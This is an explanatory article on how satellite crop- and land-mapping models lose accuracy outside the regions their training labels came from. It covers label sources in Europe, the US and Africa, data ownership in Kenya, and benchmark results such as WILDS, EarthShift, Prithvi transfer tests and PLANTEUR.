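# Geographic distribution shift: how satellite and imaging models fail outside their training regions, and who bears the cost

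## How satellite images become maps, and what changes with the region

Geographic distribution shift is a difference between the places that supplied a model's training data and the places where people use the model. It particularly affects models that turn satellite images into maps of crops, forests, buildings or poverty, because the maps have to cover every place and the labelled examples seldom do. Zhang, Betti and colleagues (2026), in *OT on the Map*, describe how researchers usually train a model on regions with plenty of data, often in Western countries, and then apply it to regions with little, often in the Global South. Climate, terrain and ways of building and farming differ between these regions, so accuracy measured in the first may not hold in the second.

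Forest carbon claims under the United Nations' REDD+ mechanism depend on these maps for forest extent, and aid organisations use them to assess disaster damage and find communities at risk. *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO products* (Sialelli, Young and colleagues, 2026), a guide for makers of Earth observation (EO) maps, describes both uses.

### From a pixel to a map

Many crop maps begin with Sentinel-2, a European satellite mission whose images are free to use. Its sensor records brightness in 13 bands, or slices of the light spectrum, compared with three in an ordinary colour photograph. NASA lists four bands with pixels 10 metres across (blue, green, red and near-infrared), six at 20 metres and three at 60. One hectare of farmland holds a hundred of the 10-metre pixels. A pixel that straddles two fields, called a mixed pixel, records a blend of both.

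Plants stand out because of the way leaves treat light. Chlorophyll absorbs most visible light for photosynthesis, while the cell structure of the leaf strongly reflects near-infrared light, as NASA's *Measuring Vegetation (NDVI & EVI)* explains. The normalised difference vegetation index, or NDVI, turns this contrast into one number between −1 and 1:

NDVI = (near-infrared − red) / (near-infrared + red)

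A dense crop that reflects 45% of near-infrared light and 5% of red light has an NDVI of (0.45 − 0.05) / (0.45 + 0.05), or 0.8. Bare soil that reflects 22% of near-infrared light and 18% of red light has an NDVI of 0.1.

One image rarely identifies a crop, since most fields are green at some point in the year. A sequence of images carries more information, because a field's NDVI typically rises as the crop grows and falls as it ripens, at dates and speeds that differ from crop to crop. Two Sentinel-2 satellites together pass over each place every five days, but clouds leave gaps in the sequence. Map-makers discard the cloudy pixels or merge several dates into one composite, losing some detail. The number of days merged can change how the land appears. NASA shows a 10-day composite of Borneo from September 1999 in which heavy cloud made parts of the forested island look almost bare, and a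 30-day composite in which the forest is clearly visible.

In *Invariant Features for Global Crop Type Classification*, Tong and Wang (2025) give a crop classifier ten of the 13 bands over a full year. Ten bands every five days would come to 730 numbers for each pixel, before clouds remove some of them. For countries in the Southern Hemisphere, Tong and Wang start the year in July instead of January so that the growing seasons line up.

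Each of these sequences then needs a label, the answer the model should learn to give. Rolf, Klemmer and colleagues (2024) stress in *Mission Critical* that satellite labels, unlike those for ordinary photographs, are often made without looking at an image. For example, someone visits a field and writes down "maize" with the coordinates and date, and a researcher later pairs that record with satellite observations from the same place and time. In Tong and Wang's data, the Belgian, French and Dutch labels come from farmers' own declarations.

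The classifier is a function that takes the numbers for a pixel and returns a class. WorldCereal, a global cropland and crop-type mapping system that Sialelli and colleagues use as their running example, uses gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Training adjusts the trees until their predictions closely match the labels. The trained classifier then assigns a class to every pixel in the area, and these classes form the map. At 10 metres, the world's land comes to nearly 1.5 trillion pixels, according to Rolf and colleagues. For its 2021 maps, WorldCereal spent most of a computing budget of about €100,000 on preparing the imagery.

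Data platforms process the same satellite images in slightly different ways, so a team that trains a model on images from one platform and makes its map with images from another introduces a shift even if the region stays the same. The finished map also needs its own accuracy check, because a good score on examples held out from training does not establish the map's accuracy. This check compares the map with reference data, which are trusted labels kept apart from training, at locations drawn at random with known probabilities. WorldCereal's makers did this for their cropland layer, but Sialelli and colleagues complain that many maps are published without adequate validation.

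### Foundation models and embeddings

Developers build geospatial foundation models because satellite images are plentiful but labels are scarce. They first train a large model on mostly unlabelled satellite data, for instance by hiding some dates or sensors in a sequence and having the model fill them in. Presto, a small model of this type, learns this way. Developers then adapt the trained model to a task with a modest number of labels. Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, describe the promise as reuse across sensors, places and tasks with little extra effort.

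The adapted classifier usually works with an embedding, a list of numbers the model produces to summarise a place or image. *AlphaEarth Foundations* (Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues, 2025) introduced a Google DeepMind model of the same name that reduces a year of observations of each 10-metre square to 64 numbers, which take up 64 bytes. Google DeepMind has released these embeddings for the world's land for every year from 2017 to 2024. To map a crop, a user can take a few hundred labelled points and give every other pixel the class of the point with the nearest embedding.

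Worldwide pretraining gives the model images from every continent, but labels still come only from the places that have them. Tong and Wang treat it as an open question whether pretraining gives the same crop similar embeddings across regions or encodes each region's climate and terrain, which would make transfer harder. The literature is a poor guide to choosing between models, since Corley and colleagues found 401 different benchmarks in 152 papers and conclude that nobody can rank the models. Working map services had hardly adopted foundation models by 2025, according to *Deploying Geospatial Foundation Models in the Real World* (2025).

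### Three forms of shift

Write x for the input, such as a year of band values for one pixel, and y for its label. The training data follow a joint distribution p(x, y), which gives the probability of meeting each combination of input and label. Geographic distribution shift means that this distribution is different where the model is used:

p_train(x, y) ≠ p_use(x, y)

*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) frames the problem in these terms and looks for a bound on a model's error in the new setting, based on its error in the old one and the distance between the two distributions. Unless that distance is limited, a low training error does not guarantee a low error elsewhere. The framework also allows one x to have several possible labels, each with a probability, which suits farming because two different crops can produce the same sequence of band values.

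The joint distribution of images x and crops y can be factored in two ways, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y), where p(y|x) is the probability of a crop given the image and p(x|y) is the probability of an image given the crop. The forms of shift differ in which of these factors changes.

The same crop can look different in satellite images of different regions. *Satellite-based Rabi rice paddy field mapping in India* (2025) reports that the timing of rice cultivation varies by up to 50 days between districts in the Indian state of Telangana, so its method sets thresholds separately for each district. A classifier trained only on an early district has no examples of fields that turn green seven weeks later. If no other crop follows that later pattern, the pattern still identifies rice, but the training data doesn't include it. This is covariate shift, in which p(x) changes but p(y|x) does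 not. Tong and Wang note that a crop may also grow faster or slower in another region, and that soil and management alter its overall brightness.

**The share of each crop changes.** Suppose a certain NDVI curve is twice as common among maize fields as among sorghum fields. Where maize covers 80% of the cropland and sorghum 20%, a field with this curve is maize with probability 1.6 / 1.8, or 89%. If the shares are reversed, the probability falls to 0.4 / 1.2, or 33%, and sorghum becomes the better guess, although neither crop looks any different. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) defines label shift as a change in p(y) while p(x|y) stays the same. The way a dataset is assembled can also produce label shift. Tong and Wang's dataset has no Australian wheat, a major crop there, because their Australian source puts all winter crops into a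 single class.

**The same image can mean different crops in different districts.** Suppose maize and sorghum look alike from above except for their timing. Farmers in one district sow maize three weeks before sorghum, and farmers in the next district do the opposite. The two districts can have the same set of curves and the same area of each crop, yet an early curve means maize in one and sorghum in the other. This is concept shift, a change in p(y|x) with p(x) unchanged.

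Concept shift is the hardest to deal with because unlabelled images may not reveal it. In the example, the images from the second district, taken together, match those from the first, so only labels from the ground would show the reversal. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) reports that, for medical scans, reweighting the training examples or aligning the two sets of images can partly correct for changes in p(x) or p(y), but neither is guaranteed to work once p(y|x) has changed. In the maize and sorghum arithmetic, p(y|x) also changed, but only because the shares did, so anyone who knows the new shares can correct for it. A move between continents will often bring all three forms of shift at once.

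### Rare regions and absent regions

A region can be scarce in the training data or missing from it altogether. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), in *WILDS*, a collection of datasets for testing models under realistic shifts, give the distinction a precise form. They treat all data as a mixture of domains, which for maps are regions, each with its own fixed distribution P of inputs and labels. The training data are then

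q₁P₁ + q₂P₂ + q₃P₃ + …

where each weight q is a region's share of the training examples. The test data mix the same distributions with other weights. A rare region has a small training weight, and an absent region has a weight of zero. The machine-learning names are subpopulation shift for the rare case and domain generalization for the absent one.

A rare region has at least some labels, so a developer can give them more weight in training and measure the model's errors there. The developer can do neither for an absent region until someone collects labels, and has to hope that what holds across the known regions also holds in the new one. Researchers imitate this situation with a held-out region, which they leave out of training entirely and use only for testing.

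Whether a place counts as covered by a dataset depends on how regions are drawn. Tong and Wang say that "Australia" in their dataset is Queensland and "China" is the north-east of the country. A developer who counted by country would treat both as covered, even though a farmer in Western Australia or Yunnan lives outside the sampled areas.

### Measures of accuracy

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 pixels, 200 are cropland. A map labels 150 pixels as cropland, of which 120 are correctly labeled and 30 are not. The map also misses the other 80 cropland pixels.

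| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all pixels with the correct class | 890 / 1,000 = 89% |
| Precision (user's accuracy) | Share of mapped cropland that is cropland | 120 / 150 = 80% |
| Recall (producer's accuracy) | Share of real cropland that the map finds | 120 / 200 = 60% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of the two: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 69% |
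| Intersection over union (IoU), cropland | Overlap of mapped and real cropland, divided by their combined area | 120 / 230 = 52% |
| mIoU | Mean of the IoU over all classes, here cropland (52%) and other land (88%) | 70% |

Map-makers use the names in brackets. Accuracy makes a map look better than it is when one class dominates. In this example, a map showing no cropland would have 80% accuracy but zero recall. F1 guards against this because it is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. With a precision of 100% and a recall of 10%, F1 is 18%.

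All of these measures can hide poor accuracy in one region. Suppose 95% of the test images come from a region where the model scores 90%, and 5% from a region where it scores 50%. Average accuracy is 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 50 = 88%, while worst-region accuracy, the accuracy in the region where the model does worst, is 50%. If the model got every image in the second region wrong, the average would still be 85.5%. The 88% also holds only for that mix of images, and a user who applies the model equally in both regions should expect 70%.

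### How the problem entered machine learning

Researchers had studied distribution shift in land-cover mapping and other fields for years before satellite images became a standard test of it. Hu, Robinson and Dilkina ran an early test across whole continents in *Model Generalization in Deep Learning Applications for Land Cover Mapping* (2021, first circulated in 2020). They used 180,662 image patches from around the world, each 2.56 kilometres across, with ten Sentinel-2 bands as input and eight land classes as output. They trained one neural network per continent, held out a fifth of that continent's scenes, and compared the network's accuracy on those scenes with its accuracy on every other continent. In their results table, the network trained on Europe reached 79.2% in Europe and 51.0% in Africa. Their text gives 70.5% and 42.4%, so the levels are uncertain, but the loss is about 28 percentage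 points either way.

The direction of the result is more reliable than its size. The labels came from an older satellite product with 500-metre blocks and an accuracy of only about 81%, so some of the apparent errors are errors in the labels. The scenes set aside at home were also used to decide when to stop training, which favours the home score. Not every network did best at home, since the one trained on North America scored 52.9% there and 67.4% in Europe. Hu and colleagues grouped the images by their average band values and found that the continents contain different mixes of landscape, with desert types almost confined to Africa and Asia. This is consistent with a change in the images but doesn't rule out the other forms of shift.

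WILDS made such comparisons routine. Two of its ten datasets use satellite images, one to classify land use and one to estimate household wealth in 23 countries. The land-use test combines both settings, because the test years are absent from training while every region is present, some with few images. Koh and colleagues judge models on it by worst-region accuracy, which brought that measure into common use alongside average accuracy. *EarthShift* (Doerksen and Kerner, 2026) has since introduced a benchmark devoted entirely to real shifts in Earth observation.

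## Where training labels come from and which places lack them

Sentinel-2 images nearly all of the world's land without anyone having to request it, so it covers fields in Malawi much as it does fields in France. Crop labels are harder to get because an analyst can often tell cropland from forest in a sharp image but can rarely tell maize from sorghum. Somebody has to see the crop or ask the farmer. Farmers also change crops, so last year's label may be wrong this year. Map-makers get labels cheaply where a government already records what farmers grow, but elsewhere a project has to pay to collect them.

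PLACE, an organisation that collects aerial and street imagery with governments, writes in *AI Has a Geography Problem* that the training data for many geospatial models come largely from North America and Europe, but it gives no count. *A region-wide, multi-year set of crop field boundary labels for Africa* (Estes, Wussah and colleagues, 2024) reports that two recent multi-country collections of field outlines, Fields of the World and GloCAB, together cover only three African countries. Totals by continent are hard to compare because datasets use different units (parcels, points or traced images).

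Africa also has far more agricultural data than labelled fields. Geyman, Ferris and colleagues (2025) assembled 535,844 georeferenced crop yield observations from across the continent. But a yield, the harvest per hectare, can't be used to label a 10-metre pixel unless someone has tied it to a particular field.

### Records that governments already keep

In the European Union, crop labels are a by-product of farm subsidies. Farmers who claim area-based payments declare each year what they grow on each parcel, and the authorities keep the parcel outlines in a Land Parcel Identification System (LPIS). The authorities check claims and can cut payments to farmers who declare too much, so farmers have a reason to be accurate. *Towards Space-to-Ground Data Availability for Agriculture Monitoring* (2022) explains that researchers can easily attach the declared crops to Sentinel images because the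 parcels and the images both carry coordinates.

The archive covers only land for which someone claims a subsidy. Member states set a minimum area or payment below which a farm receives nothing, so some of the smallest farms are missing even in well-covered countries. A country without area-based subsidies has no reason to build such an archive.

Researchers often take labels from the Cropland Data Layer, a crop map of the United States that the US Department of Agriculture publishes every year. The department trains a classifier largely on what farmers report to its Farm Service Agency when they take part in federal programmes, then uses the classifier to fill in the remaining land. A model trained on the map therefore learns from another model's predictions, including its errors. Farmers report most often on the crops the programmes cover, such as maize, soybeans and wheat, so the labels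 are better for large fields of common crops than for vegetables or small mixed farms.

Sub-Saharan Africa has little of either source, but many of its countries run household surveys that record crops. *Understanding the Requirements for Surveys to Support Satellite-Based Crop Type Mapping* (2021) describes the surveys in Malawi and Ethiopia, which the national statistical offices run with World Bank support. In Malawi, an enumerator asks the household what it grew on each plot. If the plot is within two hours' travel, the enumerator goes there with the farmer and uses a handheld GPS unit to record the position of one corner, then walks around the edge to record the outline. Ethiopia's 2018/19 survey recorded only the corner.

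Statisticians designed these household samples to measure consumption and poverty, so they cover what farming households grow but leave out large commercial farms and plots too far away to visit. Statistical offices also keep the locations confidential, so a developer who downloads the survey answers can learn that a household grew maize but not which pixels to label.

### Fields traced on screen

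People can also draw labels directly on the images. This works for field outlines, which are visible from above, but not for the crops inside them. Estes and colleagues hired labellers to trace fields at 33,746 sites across sub-Saharan Africa, on images from 2017 to 2023. The team picked the sites, each about 500 metres across, at random from land that an earlier map showed as at least half cropland. Several people traced some of the sites, and each person's tracing of a site counts as a separate label, for a total of 42,403.

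To measure quality, the team secretly gave each labeller some sites that experts had already traced, at first one site in ten and later one in fifty. Average agreement with the experts, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.75 for total field extent, 0.33 for the number of fields and 0.05 for the position of field edges.

The 0.75 is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks because it includes agreement on land outside fields. At a site that is half field, a labeller who drew a single outline round everything would still score 0.5. The two lower scores mean that labellers often found the right patch of farmland but disagreed with the experts about where one field stopped and the next began. The experts' own judgments were also inconsistent, as two supervisors who rated the same 190 tracings agreed on whether a tracing passed only 74% of the time.

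Much of the difficulty comes from the images, whose pixels of almost 5 metres are too coarse to separate the smallest fields. Estes and colleagues warn that the labels favour larger fields and that models trained on them are unlikely to do well on fields under one hectare. In nearly all the Ethiopian areas they summarised, the median field was smaller than half a hectare. Those medians come from the same labels, so the true figures may be lower.

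### What label errors do to training and testing

The pattern of labelling errors matters more than their number. If labellers confuse field and non-field at random in 20% of cases, 80% of the labels on pixels that look like field are still right, and a model with enough examples can learn the correct answer. But if labellers consistently leave out fields under half a hectare, the model learns to leave them out too, and more labels of the same kind will not help.

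In testing, even random errors do harm. Take a map with two classes and a true accuracy of a, and compare it with reference labels that are wrong at random with probability e. A pixel counts as correct if the map and the label are both right or both wrong, so the measured accuracy is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

A map that is 90% accurate will score 88.4% in a region where 2% of the labels are wrong, and 74% in a region where 20% are wrong. Its measured accuracy drops by 14 percentage points even though the map is equally good in both regions. Label errors may explain part of any measured gap between Europe and Africa.

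Label errors can also inflate a map's measured accuracy. If the map and the labels both miss the same small fields, the missed pixels count as correct. Estes and colleagues suggest using the weaker labels only for training, where neural networks tolerate some error, and keeping the best for fine-tuning and final validation. This is hardest in regions that have few labels to divide.

### How many plots a survey needs

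A statistical office with a fixed budget has to choose between visiting more plots and recording each plot more carefully. *Understanding the Requirements for Surveys to Support Satellite-Based Crop Type Mapping* tested this choice by simulation. Its researchers, who worked at the World Bank and two companies, started with Malawian plots that had full outlines, discarded information to imitate cheaper surveys, and trained a model to separate maize from other crops each time. They combined seven ways of using a plot's location, 50 sample sizes, five minimum plot sizes and three choices of optical and radar imagery, and ran each combination five times, for a total of 26,250 experiments. The Ethiopian data, which had only plot corners, served as a partial check.

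With full outlines, performance improved little beyond about 4,000 plots. Corner points from 7,000 plots performed roughly as well as outlines from 3,000, provided the researchers averaged the satellite values over each whole plot. A corner makes a poor training example because the pixel there often includes land outside the plot, and the GPS reading may be a few metres off.

According to the researchers, recording all of a plot's corners is nearly as good as recording its full outline, and an enumerator who can take only one point should take it near the middle of the plot. They also advise developers to keep the smallest plots in the training data, since dropping them usually made the model worse when it had to classify plots of all sizes.

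The method used to record location typically changed accuracy by no more than 2.5 percentage points, but small differences add up over a whole country. In Malawi, the other methods produced maize area estimates 0.16 to 0.47 million hectares (8% to 24%) higher than the best method did. These percentages compare models with each other, not with a count on the ground, so the true errors could be larger or smaller.

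Even the best model was fairly weak. Its accuracy was 75%, but the dominance of maize in Malawi can inflate that figure. The researchers therefore also used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect prediction, and the highest value was about 0.3. Extra labels stopped helping in Malawi at 4,000 plots, but having that many does not guarantee a good map. The training and test plots also came from the same districts, so the results don't show how well the model would do in a district that no enumerator had visited.

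### Photographs taken from the road

*Western AI Models "Fail Spectacularly" in Farms and Forests Abroad* (Chandran, 2026), an article for the news site Rest of World, describes how Catherine Nakalembe, a geographer at the University of Maryland, set out to map crops in western Kenya. She had plenty of satellite data but no AI that could recognise the local crops. To collect crop labels more cheaply than with field surveys, she fitted cameras to the helmets of dozens of volunteers, who according to Chandran took more than 5 million images in two weeks.

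The published Kenyan dataset is much smaller. In the University of Maryland's *Helmets Labeling Crops* (2025), a team member puts it at 32,804 images, which field agents took while riding along rural roads in the long rainy seasons of 2021 and 2022. Devex's *How to make satellite data useful for farmers facing climate change* mentions hundreds of thousands of images from several days of tests in Kenya and Uganda, so the larger figures may include raw footage or other campaigns. Map-makers can use only the labelled points that remain after checking.

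The team produces those points by running the photographs through software called Street2Sat. *Helmets Labeling Crops using Street2Sat*, from NASA Harvest, NASA's food security and agriculture programme, describes the result as labelled points on crop fields that developers can pair with satellite images. Each photograph records the motorcycle's location, so the point has to be moved from the road into the field. The process rejected 28,580 of the Kenyan images, or 87%. Two reviewers then checked each point against satellite imagery, and a partner at Kenya's agriculture ministry provided further oversight.

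The *Helmets Kenya Crop Type Dataset* has 4,925 points from 16 counties. Of these, 4,351 are maize, 301 sugarcane, 140 banana and 106 wheat. Only 27 points cover all other crops, including beans, rice and cassava, so the dataset can help a model recognise maize but is of little use for cassava.

The team had difficulty mapping maize in Nakuru County with the data. Overall accuracy was 71.1%, recall was 58.2% and precision was 45.7%, so more than half of the area mapped as maize was something else, even though the labels were from Kenya and people had checked them.

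A roadside camera also misses every field that can't be seen from the road. Surveys on foot can have a similar bias. For the *Ground reference dataset for crop type mapping and monitoring in four districts* of Rwanda, enumerators visited only places within a kilometre of a road. The organisers chose these places using an earlier crop map, which came from a model trained outside Rwanda. The map's mistakes therefore affected which fields the enumerators saw.

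Roadside photography is easier where other records already exist. *Space2Ground 2.0* (2026) reports that a single operator in Cyprus drove more than 10,000 kilometres in 2022 and collected over 900,000 images. In *Towards Space-to-Ground Data Availability for Agriculture Monitoring*, European researchers use the camera's position and compass direction to find the parcel on either side of the road, then copy the crop from its LPIS record, so nobody has to recognise the crop in the photograph.

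Thailand lacked ground labels, so *Combining Deep Learning and Street View Imagery to Map Smallholder Crop Types* (2023) derived crop labels from existing Google Street View photographs. Experts labelled a sample by hand to train a classifier, which then helped turn 89,000 images into crop labels. About 800,000 Street View images of Thai fields exist, but only those taken during the growing season are useful, and the method doesn't work in countries without Street View coverage.

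### Who owns locally gathered data

The Lacuna Fund, NASA and the Swiss Re Foundation supported the Kenyan helmet project, and the team put its data in a public archive with the names of more than 50 Kenyan data collectors. A Kenyan ministry, a foreign university and a commercial developer can all use the labels, but open publication does not by itself give the farmers or the data collectors a share of what others earn from them.

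Kenya's government wants more control over agricultural data. In the *Draft Kenya Agricultural Data, Information and Digital Policy* (2026), the Ministry of Agriculture and Livestock Development calls data and digital technologies "strategic national assets" and complains that most digital farming initiatives are donor-driven and uncoordinated. The ministry has its own digital register, which listed more than 7.2 million farmers at the end of 2025, and uses it to distribute subsidised farm inputs. It acknowledges that the country has no clear policy and legal framework for agricultural data and offers the draft as a basis for one.

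In *Building Scalable Food Security Solutions with Satellite Data and AI*, NASA Harvest writes that Kenyan government institutions will own and run ADAPT-Kenya, a planned national system for crop data. But the Gates Foundation and Microsoft's AI for Good Lab are funding it, and NASA Harvest and Microsoft coordinate the work. The partners promise open data and software that does not tie Kenya to one platform. Because crop labels go out of date, Kenya will also need a budget for new fieldwork to keep the system running after the initial funding ends.

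Under PLACE's contracts, a government can own the images of its territory while firms abroad build products from them. PLACE explains in *Building a mapping data trust for People and Planet* that it collects imagery at no cost to the government and gives the government ownership. A licensed copy goes into a trust in the United Kingdom, which holds it permanently. PLACE requires the government's consent and a licence that lets the trust pass the data on, including for commercial products. Its members include companies, universities, charities and government bodies.

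In both arrangements the state owns the data, and a farmer whose field appears in it may have no say. Digital Green (2023), a non-profit that launched a data-sharing platform with Kenya's agricultural research organisation, observes that farmers often lack control or ownership of their own data. It adds that private organisations do not want to share their data, and that government agencies lack the accurate data they need to allocate subsidies.

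## How much accuracy is lost in regions outside the training data

Researchers usually measure the loss by comparing a model's performance on places that resemble its training data with its performance on places that do not. Published losses range from about a fifth to more than half. Much of that range comes from differences in test design, such as which regions count as new, which metric the researchers use and how they average it.

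### Losses across many tasks

Doerksen and Kerner built EarthShift from pairs of datasets that cover the same task but differ in source, period, location or sensor. A model can then be trained on one dataset and tested on realistic changes in the other. They tested eight geospatial foundation models on 11 tasks that cover five types of shift. The models did around 20% worse on the shifted data, whatever their architecture, size or training method. The figure was 15–20% in the first version of the paper.

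General-purpose vision models and models with no pretraining lost a similar share. Pretraining on satellite archives may raise a model's scores, but it did not make models more robust to shift in these tests. No single model was the most robust to all five types of shift. With full fine-tuning, each of the top three models came first on one or two types.

The 20% covers all five types, so it is not an estimate of the geographic loss alone. *RSPDBench* (2026), a benchmark for defects in satellite images, points out that EarthShift and similar tests change several factors at once, which makes failures hard to attribute. For example, a dataset from another continent may also come from a different year and labelling team.

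Gordon, Belongie and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *MMEarth-Bench*, using five environmental tasks and data from around the world. Pretraining tended to help when there were few labels, but the models still generalised poorly to new places.

### Land-use images by continent

On the WILDS land-use test, a standard baseline reported in 2025 was more accurate than one from 2021, but the gap between average and worst-region accuracy was nearly as large. Models in this test sort satellite images from more than 200 countries into 62 classes, and each continent counts as a region. In 2021, Koh and colleagues' standard baseline had an accuracy of 53.0% on average and 32.3% in Africa, its worst region, a gap of 20.7 percentage points. *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts* (Crasto and Rolf, 2025) reports a standard baseline with 67.1% on average and 47.6%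 in the worst region, a gap of 19.5 points.

Between 2021 and 2025, average and worst-region accuracy both rose by about 15 percentage points, so the gap between them narrowed only slightly, from 20.7 points to 19.5. Measured by errors, the worst region fell slightly further behind, as its error rate went from 1.4 to 1.6 times the average. Crasto and Rolf's own method, which also uses each image's location, raised worst-region accuracy to 55.8%.

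These scores are for rare regions, not absent ones, and the test's change of years may account for part of the loss.

The WILDS wealth test groups places into urban and rural areas. Crasto and Rolf's baseline predictions have a correlation of 0.78 with measured wealth overall, but only 0.45 in the worse group. This drop comes from looking within one group, not from moving to a new region, and some of it would occur even with a fair model. Cities are generally richer than the countryside, so a model can get a respectable overall correlation just by telling them apart, but that doesn't help it predict wealth within either group.

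Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli (2025), in *Analysing Satellite Imagery Classification under Spatial Domain Shift across Geographic Regions*, built a larger dataset, DSGR, because existing ones did not capture geographic shift well. They name Africa and Oceania as under-represented regions. The training methods they compared for unseen regions performed about equally, and weakly. Ordinary training, which minimises average error, did better than recent specialised methods when it started from CLIP, a general vision model trained on captioned web images. Like EarthShift's results, these show no special advantage for models built for satellite data.

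### A US crop model on other continents

Many users download a finished model and apply it to their own area without further training. *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model* (Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) tested this practice at 37 sites in 12 countries. The developers of Prithvi, a foundation model from NASA and IBM, had adapted this version to crop mapping with about 5,000 labelled image samples from the United States. It uses three images taken during the year to assign each 30-metre pixel to one of 13 classes. Kolluru and colleagues compared its output with each region's established crop or land-cover map.

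| Region | Sites | Overall accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 12 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| South America | 7 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Canada | 9 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Europe | 9 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The region where Prithvi transfers worst depends on the metric. Its overall accuracy is lowest in Europe, at 62% of the US score. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all classes, so a rare crop counts as much as a common one. It is lowest in Canada, at 48% of the US score, compared with 73% in Europe. Kolluru and colleagues explain that a few land-cover classes dominate the Canadian sites, where the model recognises the common classes but misses the minor crops.

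The comparison also favours the United States, where the reference map is the Cropland Data Layer. The model was trained on labels from that map, so it has learned the map's definitions and some of its errors. Elsewhere, Kolluru and colleagues had to translate the local map's classes into the American ones.

Accuracy varies more between individual sites than between regional averages. In the United States, it was 0.84 at Kearney, Nebraska, but 0.46 at Dimmitt, Texas. In Europe, it was 0.56 at Thizy-les-Bourgs, France, and 0.24 at Ravenna, Italy. The test has no African or Asian sites, so it doesn't cover the regions with the fewest labels.

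Part of the loss may come from the choice of image dates. At eight sites, Kolluru and colleagues ran the model once with images from the local growing season and once with images from outside it, keeping the place, year and reference map the same. Accuracy was lower with the out-of-season images at all eight sites, and at Urbana, Illinois, it fell from 0.76 to 0.10. F1 for crops dropped to between 12% and 19% of its in-season value, while land-cover classes such as water and natural vegetation kept 66% to 93% of theirs. A user who applies American growing-season dates to a country with another crop calendar could therefore lose most of the model's skill with crops and wrongly attribute the loss to distance from the training region.

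Accuracy also depends on the number of classes. Merging the most commonly confused classes, which reduced the total from 13 to 10, raised accuracy by an average of 8.4 percentage points, about a third of the difference between the United States and Europe.

Models that predict crop yields have proved at least as hard to transfer. Their accuracy is measured with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average. Reviewing earlier work, Kolluru and colleagues report that embeddings from AlphaEarth and an earlier Prithvi model reached an R² of about 0.80 for maize and soybeans in the United States. In Argentina and sub-Saharan Africa, accuracy collapsed when researchers tested the models on countries left out of training, and the embeddings had no advantage over simple measures computed from the images.

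*Do Foundation Model Embeddings Improve Cross-Country Crop Yield Generalisation?* (2026) uses 6,404 maize yields from Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, Rwanda and Tanzania, holding out one country at a time. Average yields range from 1,256 kilograms per hectare in Nigeria to 3,993 in Rwanda, so a model trained without Nigerian labels will tend to overestimate yields there. The Nigerian figures also come mostly from district statistics assigned to the centre of each district, where the image may show no maize, whereas those for the other countries come from individual farms. Holding out Nigeria therefore changes both the region and the quality of the labels, which makes the result difficult to interpret.

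### Losses within the United States

Dimmitt's low score suggests that a model can also do badly inside the country that supplied its labels. Shang, Das and Eldawy (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models for Agriculture Applications*, using three separate areas of 800 to 1,300 square kilometres in each of four states. They trained a model in the first area, used the second to choose the best version and tested it in the third. In Iowa, for example, they trained around Ames and tested around Sheldon and Sibley, in the north-west of the state. The labels came from the 2024 Cropland Data Layer.

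The table gives mIoU for crop classes only, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Iowa | Minnesota | North Carolina | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpectralGPT | 10.9 | 23.7 | 26.0 | 7.5 |
| Prithvi | 12.0 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 0.02 |
| SatMAE | 45.7 | 3.2 | not tested | not tested |

Every model had an IoU of zero on winter wheat in every state tested, and scored barely higher on sorghum. Averages over all classes understated this failure because they included forest, water and built-up land, which are easier to map. SpectralGPT's score in California was 24.0 with those classes included and 7.5 without them.

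Shang and colleagues conclude that all three models degrade sharply in a new region. The scores are low, but the paper gives no matching scores for the training areas, so the size of the drop is unknown. The low Prithvi scores in particular may be due more to the training set-up than to geography. In Kolluru and colleagues' test, the released Prithvi crop model had an accuracy of at least 0.76 at several Midwestern sites. Accuracy and mIoU are not directly comparable, but a model that works that well in Nebraska and Illinois should not fail almost completely on Minnesota maize. Shang and colleagues ran each model only once and are still checking SatMAE's results for an error in the class numbering.

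They also tested how well the models identified pixels that had changed class between 2023 and 2024. F1 was between 68% and 86% in Minnesota and between 19% and 27% in California. They attribute the difference to the regions, since all three models did best and worst in the same states, but crop rotation could explain much of it. Many farmers in the Corn Belt alternate maize and soybeans, while California has large areas of orchards and vineyards that stay in place for decades. A higher rate of change can raise F1 by itself, since a map that marks every pixel as changed has an F1 of 75% when 60% of pixels change and 18% when 10% do.

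These results and the spread among Kolluru and colleagues' US sites make it likely that accuracy losses also occur in a rich country with plentiful labels, but do not show how large those losses are.

### Unseen islands in the French tropics

France offers a cleaner comparison because it keeps the same kind of farm records in the tropics as in Europe. *PLANTEUR* (Wolters, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) uses these records to benchmark crop mapping in Réunion, Guadeloupe, Martinique, Guyane, Mayotte and Saint-Martin. It extends PASTIS, a widely used benchmark limited to metropolitan France. PLANTEUR's developers work at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which also makes OlmoEarth, one of the model families they tested.

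PLANTEUR contains 2,750 satellite image sequences, each covering 128 by 128 pixels at 10-metre resolution. The labels come from farmers' declarations for 2019 and cover seven crop classes: meadow, orchard, sugarcane, banana, pineapple, tropical tubers, and a combined class for fruit, vegetables and flowers. An eighth class, background, covers everything else. Wolters and colleagues left out crops with too few labelled pixels, including coffee and vanilla. Like other subsidy records, the declarations also omit many small farms.

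The standard test measures accuracy where local labels exist. Neighbouring images often show the same fields, so Wolters and colleagues divided the territories into cells about 11 kilometres across and put each cell entirely into training, validation or testing. In the other test, the model trains on four of the five larger territories and maps the fifth. The final score is the average over all five held-out territories.

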